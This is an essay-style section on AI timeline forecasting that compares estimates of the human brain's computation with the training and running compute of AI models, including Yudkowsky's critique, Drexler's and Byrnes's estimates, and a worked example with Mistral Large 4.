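### Yudkowsky's criticism and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). His main argument was that brains and AI systems use computation differently, so the amount a brain uses is very weak evidence of how much an AI system will need. He compared the approach to forecasting from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

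Yudkowsky argued that the computation needed for AI depends on the algorithms people know at the time. It might be far less than a brain uses if the algorithms are very good, or more than anyone could ever buy if they are poor. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would reduce the requirement at a fairly steady rate, but Yudkowsky thought the important changes were new ideas, which don't arrive on a schedule. He also noted that her median was 30 years away, as AI forecasts often are.

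Yudkowsky's chief example of an earlier failure was Moravec. The wiki page *Hans Moravec* summarises the dispute. Moravec's hardware projection for 2010 came true in 2008, yet there was no human-level AI in 2010. Cotra could explain this by saying that Moravec had overlooked the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had made a deeper mistake by assuming, without good reason, that an AI would need the same processing power as a brain.

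The example is a little unfair to Moravec, whose date of 2010 was only for a supercomputer with the brain's speed. He had also described training on much larger machines, though he left the computation this would take out of his forecast. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the example. Nobody had shown that the brain's computation and an AI's must be similar, and Cotra comes close to admitting that they may not be by giving a range of 17 orders of magnitude.

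Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published a reply the same month. He agreed that brain-based estimates can't fix the date of human-level AI, but valued them because they help to bound it. He reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so if developers could one day afford as much computation as evolution used, it would be rather surprising if they still couldn't train something comparable. Anyone who expects AI to take several more centuries would therefore need to explain why.

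This seems a reasonable use of the figures, though the bound is loose. Evolution took place across a whole planet, and a developer with 10^41 operations would still need a realistic enough environment to train in. The argument also doesn't give much of a lower limit. Yudkowsky could accept such an upper bound and still expect AI much sooner than Cotra did, since a new algorithm might need less computation than any of her reference points.

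### Past 10^24

Developers have clearly passed only one reference point, the lifetime comparison. They often keep their training compute secret, so some of the figures below are outside estimates, including Epoch AI's for GPT-4 and Grok 4. Meta published its own figure for Llama 3.1.

| Model | Year | Training compute, FLOP | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
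| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

*On AI and Compute* allowed five years for training runs to reach the 18-year milestone of 10^25, and GPT-4 passed it in four. Grok 4 has since passed the 300-year milestone of 10^26. No one had a machine with all the abilities of an adult when training runs reached 10^24, or even 20 times that, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022 and 2023.

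GPT-4 was a new kind of program. Earlier systems mostly did one thing, such as playing Go or labelling pictures, but GPT-4 could write working code, translate, and answer examination questions in law and medicine. It was trained at length on text and images, then more briefly on how to respond to people. Programmers did not enter its knowledge by hand, as some of the researchers Hanson described had tried to do. Its successors can do much longer and harder work. Those later improvements came from new training methods as well as more computation, so it is difficult to say how much either would have achieved alone.

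One reason for the shortfall is that these models learn from far more data than a person does. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 60 terabytes of text, so Moravec's guess about terabytes of knowledge was reasonable. Somebody who hears 30,000 words a day for 30 years hears about 330 million, tens of thousands of times fewer. People also learn by seeing and touching things, which this count leaves out, but they still seem to learn much more from each example.

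Even Grok 4 was trained with only about 1/2,000 of the 10^30 operations in Cotra's short-horizon case, a gap of 11 doublings. It came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used 25 times as much training compute, which is one doubling every six months. At that pace a developer would reach 10^30 in early 2031. But the performance AI companies get per dollar of chips doubles only about every 21 months, so cheaper chips would provide a factor of about nine by then. Unless better algorithms reduce the requirement first, the developer would have to make up the remaining factor of more than 200 by spending more on a single model or training it for longer.

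## Comparing the running compute of AI systems with the brain

A brain estimate is a figure for running compute, the operations per second that a finished system needs, so it can be checked against working AI systems. Suppose a program does a task about as well as people do. Its running compute is easy to measure, and dividing that by a guess at the share of the brain people use for the task gives an estimate for the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina and programs that find edges. By the late 2010s, many more abilities could be compared this way.

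### Speech, images and translation

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler made the comparison with three kinds of neural network. For speech he used Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that could transcribe English and Mandarin about as accurately as people. It needed roughly 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker. Drexler supposed that the cortex that handles sound and meaning makes up at least 1 per cent of the brain, and that transcription takes a tenth of it, or a thousandth of the whole brain:

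10^9 FLOP/s ÷ 1/1,000 = 10^12 FLOP/s

He did the same for recognising objects and for translating.

| Ability | System's running compute, FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Implied figure for the whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing one speaker | 10^9 | 1/1,000 | 10^12 |
| Recognising objects in ten images a second | 10^10 | 1/1,000 | 10^13 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10^11 | 1/100 | 10^13 |

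Moravec's retina calculation gives 10^14. Drexler concluded that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain, and AI Impacts summarises Drexler's result as a "basic functional capacity" of less than 10^15.

The shares in the third column are guesses, and the answer depends on them. If transcription uses only 1/100,000 of the brain, the speech case gives 10^14 instead of 10^12. Drexler accepted this but argued that there is a limit to how wrong the guesses can be. The speech case would put the brain above 10^15 only if transcription used less than a millionth of it, or fewer than about 86,000 of its 86 billion neurons. That seems far too few, so his upper limit is safer than any of the separate figures.

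It is harder to know whether the program and the brain tissue do the same job. Deep Speech 2 turns sounds into text, while a listener also recognises the voice, notices the mood and understands what the speaker means. Drexler tried to allow for this by counting only a tenth of the brain region.

The method also fails for tasks that brains do inefficiently. Moravec rated people at less than one instruction a second for long arithmetic. If someone doing a sum uses 1 per cent of the brain, the same division gives an absurd figure of less than 100 instructions a second for the whole brain. Drexler's tasks are much better choices because brains evolved to see, hear and talk. But his total still assumes that the rest of the brain's work needs about as little computation, for its share of the brain, as the parts he tested.

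### A language model of October 2026

Language models do a much wider range of tasks than Drexler's three systems, so they make a better test. A model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it multiplies each parameter it uses (a number learned in training) by another number and adds the result to a running total. This takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token.

The French company Mistral previewed its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and released it for anyone to download on 29 October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only a small fraction of them for each token. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and that only four of these and one shared expert work at each step. Franzen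 (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, puts the number of active parameters at 49 billion, while news.at gives about 52 billion. With the lower number:

49 × 10^9 parameters × 2 FLOPs ≈ 10^11 FLOPs per token

10^11 FLOPs × 100 tokens per second = 10^13 FLOP/s

This is a hundredth of Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. At the pace people talk, only three or four tokens a second, the model would need less than 10^12 FLOP/s. But current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, so the faster rate gives a fairer comparison.

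Other open models need similar amounts of compute. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists their sizes and their scores on an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The third column below uses the two-FLOP rule.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second | Total parameters | Index score |
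|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 8 × 10^12 | 1.0 trillion | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 8 × 10^12 | 0.75 trillion | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2 × 10^13 | 2.8 trillion | 44 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 4 × 10^12 | 0.32 trillion | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 3 × 10^12 | 0.55 trillion | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 49 billion | 10^13 | 1.05 trillion | 38 |
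| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 10^13 | 1.6 trillion | 36 |

Within this group, running compute predicts ability poorly. GLM-5.3-Flash beat the Mistral preview with little more than a third of the active parameters. Better training can also raise a model's score without making it larger. Mistral reports that three more weeks of training after the preview raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28 to 41 per cent, and that the model used 30 per cent fewer tokens.

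The two-FLOP rule leaves out some of the computation. To produce a token, a model also does comparisons with the earlier tokens in the text it is working on, known as the context, and these take more FLOPs as the text gets longer. With GPT-3's design (96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide), the comparisons would take as many FLOPs as the parameters do at about 74,000 tokens, and 13 times as many at a million, if the model could handle texts that long. Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. Newer designs reduce this computation, but a model working through a very long document can still need several times as many FLOPs as the rule suggests.

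As in brain simulations, moving data can limit speed more than arithmetic does. At one byte per parameter, generating 100 tokens a second for a single user would require reading about 5 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory. Companies reduce these memory reads by processing many users' tokens together, so that the chip can use each parameter several times after fetching it. All the examples in Mistral's instructions run the model on eight graphics processors, according to news.at.

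Outsiders can't do this calculation for the strongest closed models, because their developers don't publish the models' sizes. A model generating 100 tokens a second would need 10^15 FLOP/s only if it used 5 trillion parameters for every token, about 50 times as many as Kimi K3 uses.

### Parameters and synapses

Mistral Large 4 has about 10^12 parameters, and a human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 100 to 1,000 times as many. If each parameter were equivalent to one synapse, the model would have about as many synapses as a mouse brain, by Sandberg and Bostrom's figures.

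But a computer can use one parameter in many places. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). An image-recognition network can use the same few parameters to detect edges everywhere in a picture. In the visual cortex, each of hundreds of thousands of small patches handles its own part of the view and needs its own synapses to detect edges. A large share of synapses may therefore be near-copies of one another.

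Byrnes estimated how much information the brain holds, not counting duplicate copies. He guessed that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes and that it knows roughly 100 times as much as a person about the things language models cover. A person's knowledge of those things would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He thought a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. Spread over 10^14 synapses, that is about a thousandth of a bit each.

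The factor of 100 is the weak step. One commenter objected that it assumes a language model already holds everything a person needs for human-level language, which is the hardest part of the question. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books.

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, replied to Byrnes that a network that stores its knowledge in few parameters has to use all of them at every step, while a larger one can leave most of its connections idle. He also thinks the brain's size helps it learn from less data, since larger networks tend to learn more from each example. Mistral Large 4 is slightly more like the brain than a network that uses all its parameters at every step, because it uses only about 5 per cent of them for each token.

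Comparing parameter counts with synapse counts can also mislead because AI systems and brains perform different tasks. Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess better than any human, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

### Abilities in late 2026 and three explanations

The leading systems can do skilled work on set problems with a clear answer. Tom's Hardware reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 solves 93 per cent of Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions. The systems are less reliable when their work has to fit into somebody else's project. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the person in charge of a software project would accept a model's changes, and by Mistral's account Large 4 led the open models with only 19.7 per cent. Closed models may well do better. In a blind comparison of coding answers, graders preferred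 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over Large 4 in 78 per cent of cases. None of these tests involves controlling a body or learning a job over several months.

At least three explanations could account for how much a model can do with a hundredth of the compute in a common estimate for the brain. The estimate may be far higher than human-level AI requires. It may be about right, with present systems doing only part of what a brain does. Or the brain may spend most of its operations on learning, sensing and movement, which a computer doing office work mostly does not need. These explanations overlap, and more than one could be true.

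### The case for a low requirement

In January 2023 Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough to run human-level AI at human speed. He set a high standard, an AI that could do original science as well as John von Neumann, but allowed three years of improvements after the method became widely known. Byrnes argued as follows:

1. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^14 spikes a second.
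2. One FLOP is enough to reproduce the effect of each spike. Carlsmith had allowed up to 100.
3. Programmers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly instead of imitating neurons, which might save another factor of 100.

The first two steps give at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and the card performs 8.3 × 10^13, so Byrnes didn't need the third step to reach his conclusion. He admitted that he gave no justification for the factor of 100. In December 2025 he added an illustration from video games. The Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 million cycles a second. A program that copied it faithfully struggled to keep up on a PC running at 3 billion, about 120 times the 25 million at which cruder programs ran most games well enough. But the people who wrote the cruder programs knew which details of the console the games depended on, and nobody knows this about the brain.

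Cannell accepted 10^14 spikes a second but thought a graphics card would need far more than 10^14 FLOP/s to reproduce them. These cards reach their full speed only when they multiply complete grids of numbers. Neurons in the cortex connect to only a small share of their neighbours, so most of the grid would be zeros:

10^15 grid entries × 100 updates per second = 10^17 operations per second

He added that memory bandwidth would be an even tighter limit. Running a network with 10^14 synapses would require reading about 10^14 bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can read 10^12, so it would take 100 cards.

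Both objections are strong against a program that copies the brain's circuits, but weaker if human-level AI can work differently, as Byrnes expects. Mistral Large 4 can do a lot without copying a brain's wiring, but it is much too large for one gaming PC. Even Byrnes's revised limit of 100 gigabytes is about four times what the card can hold, though he kept his 75 per cent figure because he had allowed for errors of that size.

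Byrnes and Cannell also compared GPT-3 with the brain's language areas. Byrnes calculated that GPT-3 used about a tenth as many FLOPs as those areas do in 0.3 seconds, his guess at the time it takes to think a thought. Cannell, using slightly different assumptions, found that the two used roughly the same amount. Drexler's method has the same weakness here as with speech, because its estimate depends on how fast the model runs. If language and general knowledge take up a tenth of the brain, running Mistral Large 4 at 100 tokens a second implies 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Running it at the pace of speech implies only a few times 10^12.

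Byrnes's limit was well below the consensus of the time. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the median estimate of 108 people was that an AI as capable as a person would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, about 3,000 times his limit. Yudkowsky thought far less than Byrnes's limit might be enough. He said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

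A reply under *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* takes a middle position. It proposes running 1,000 copies of one brain-sized network on 1,000 graphics processors. The copies would share their parameters, which eases the memory problem, and each would use about a kilowatt. On this view, the hardware is already good enough, but the right algorithm is still unknown.

### The case for a high requirement

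Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They were unsure how much compute AI would need relative to the brain, and gave an 80 per cent chance that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of their estimate in either direction, or roughly 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. It estimates that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. It gives a 16 per cent chance that running costs will fall far enough, assuming that researchers have already found suitable algorithms and a way for machines to learn faster than people. Those are separate steps in the forecast, as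 are cheap robots, enough chip factories and the absence of a major war. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives 0.4 per cent.

Their brain estimate is near the top of the range that other reviewers consider plausible. According to the summary on Open Philanthropy's site, Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

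Present systems cost much less than $25 an hour to run. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 4, so an hour at 100 tokens a second costs 76 cents, plus a charge for the text the model reads. This doesn't refute Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because the model can't do nearly all human work. But anyone who still expects a requirement of 10^20 FLOP/s has to explain why the missing abilities would take ten million times as much computation as everything the model does now. Some abilities may be that much harder for computers, though nobody has identified one that clearly is.

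High estimates have continued to appear. *Structural estimates of human computation*, a forum post, puts the brain between 10^18 and 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Another post, *AI timelines on the precipice*, forecasts that the top supercomputers will reach its estimates of the brain's compute between 2031 and 2033. Two of the estimates in that second post use the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

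The Landauer limit sets a real ceiling on the brain's computation, but there is little reason to think the brain comes near it. Byrnes points out that an axon uses energy along its whole length to carry a signal, which involves no computing. He also finds it very hard to believe that each spike in the cortex stands for millions of FLOPs, as it would have to if the brain worked close to the limit.

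### Learning, sensing and movement

About four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Byrnes thinks much of its job is to make up for slow signals between neurons, a problem chips don't have. The visual cortex takes up 18 per cent of the neocortex. An AI that only reads and writes could do without much of this.

This probably does not account for a hundredfold difference. 99 per cent of the brain's computation would have to be irrelevant to office work, but Byrnes estimates that leaving out things like the sense of smell would reduce the computation by a factor of about two.

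Learning might account for more. Each person has to learn separately, while a company can train a model once and copy it. A commenter in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* gives the example of self-driving cars, which can report unfamiliar situations to a central system that then updates the whole fleet. The individual cars don't need to be able to learn, and the commenter argues that a useful machine could work with a tiny fraction of a person's neurons.

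This works well when many machines do the same job and somebody can collect their mistakes. It works less well for an AI employed as a researcher or manager, which has to deal with problems that no other copy has met. Byrnes thinks that working out unfamiliar tasks is the main thing people still do better than AI, and that human-level AI will have to keep learning while it works. He also guesses that learning involves less than 1 per cent of the spikes that cross the brain's synapses. If he is right about both, an AI could learn this way without much more running compute, and the hard part would be finding the method.
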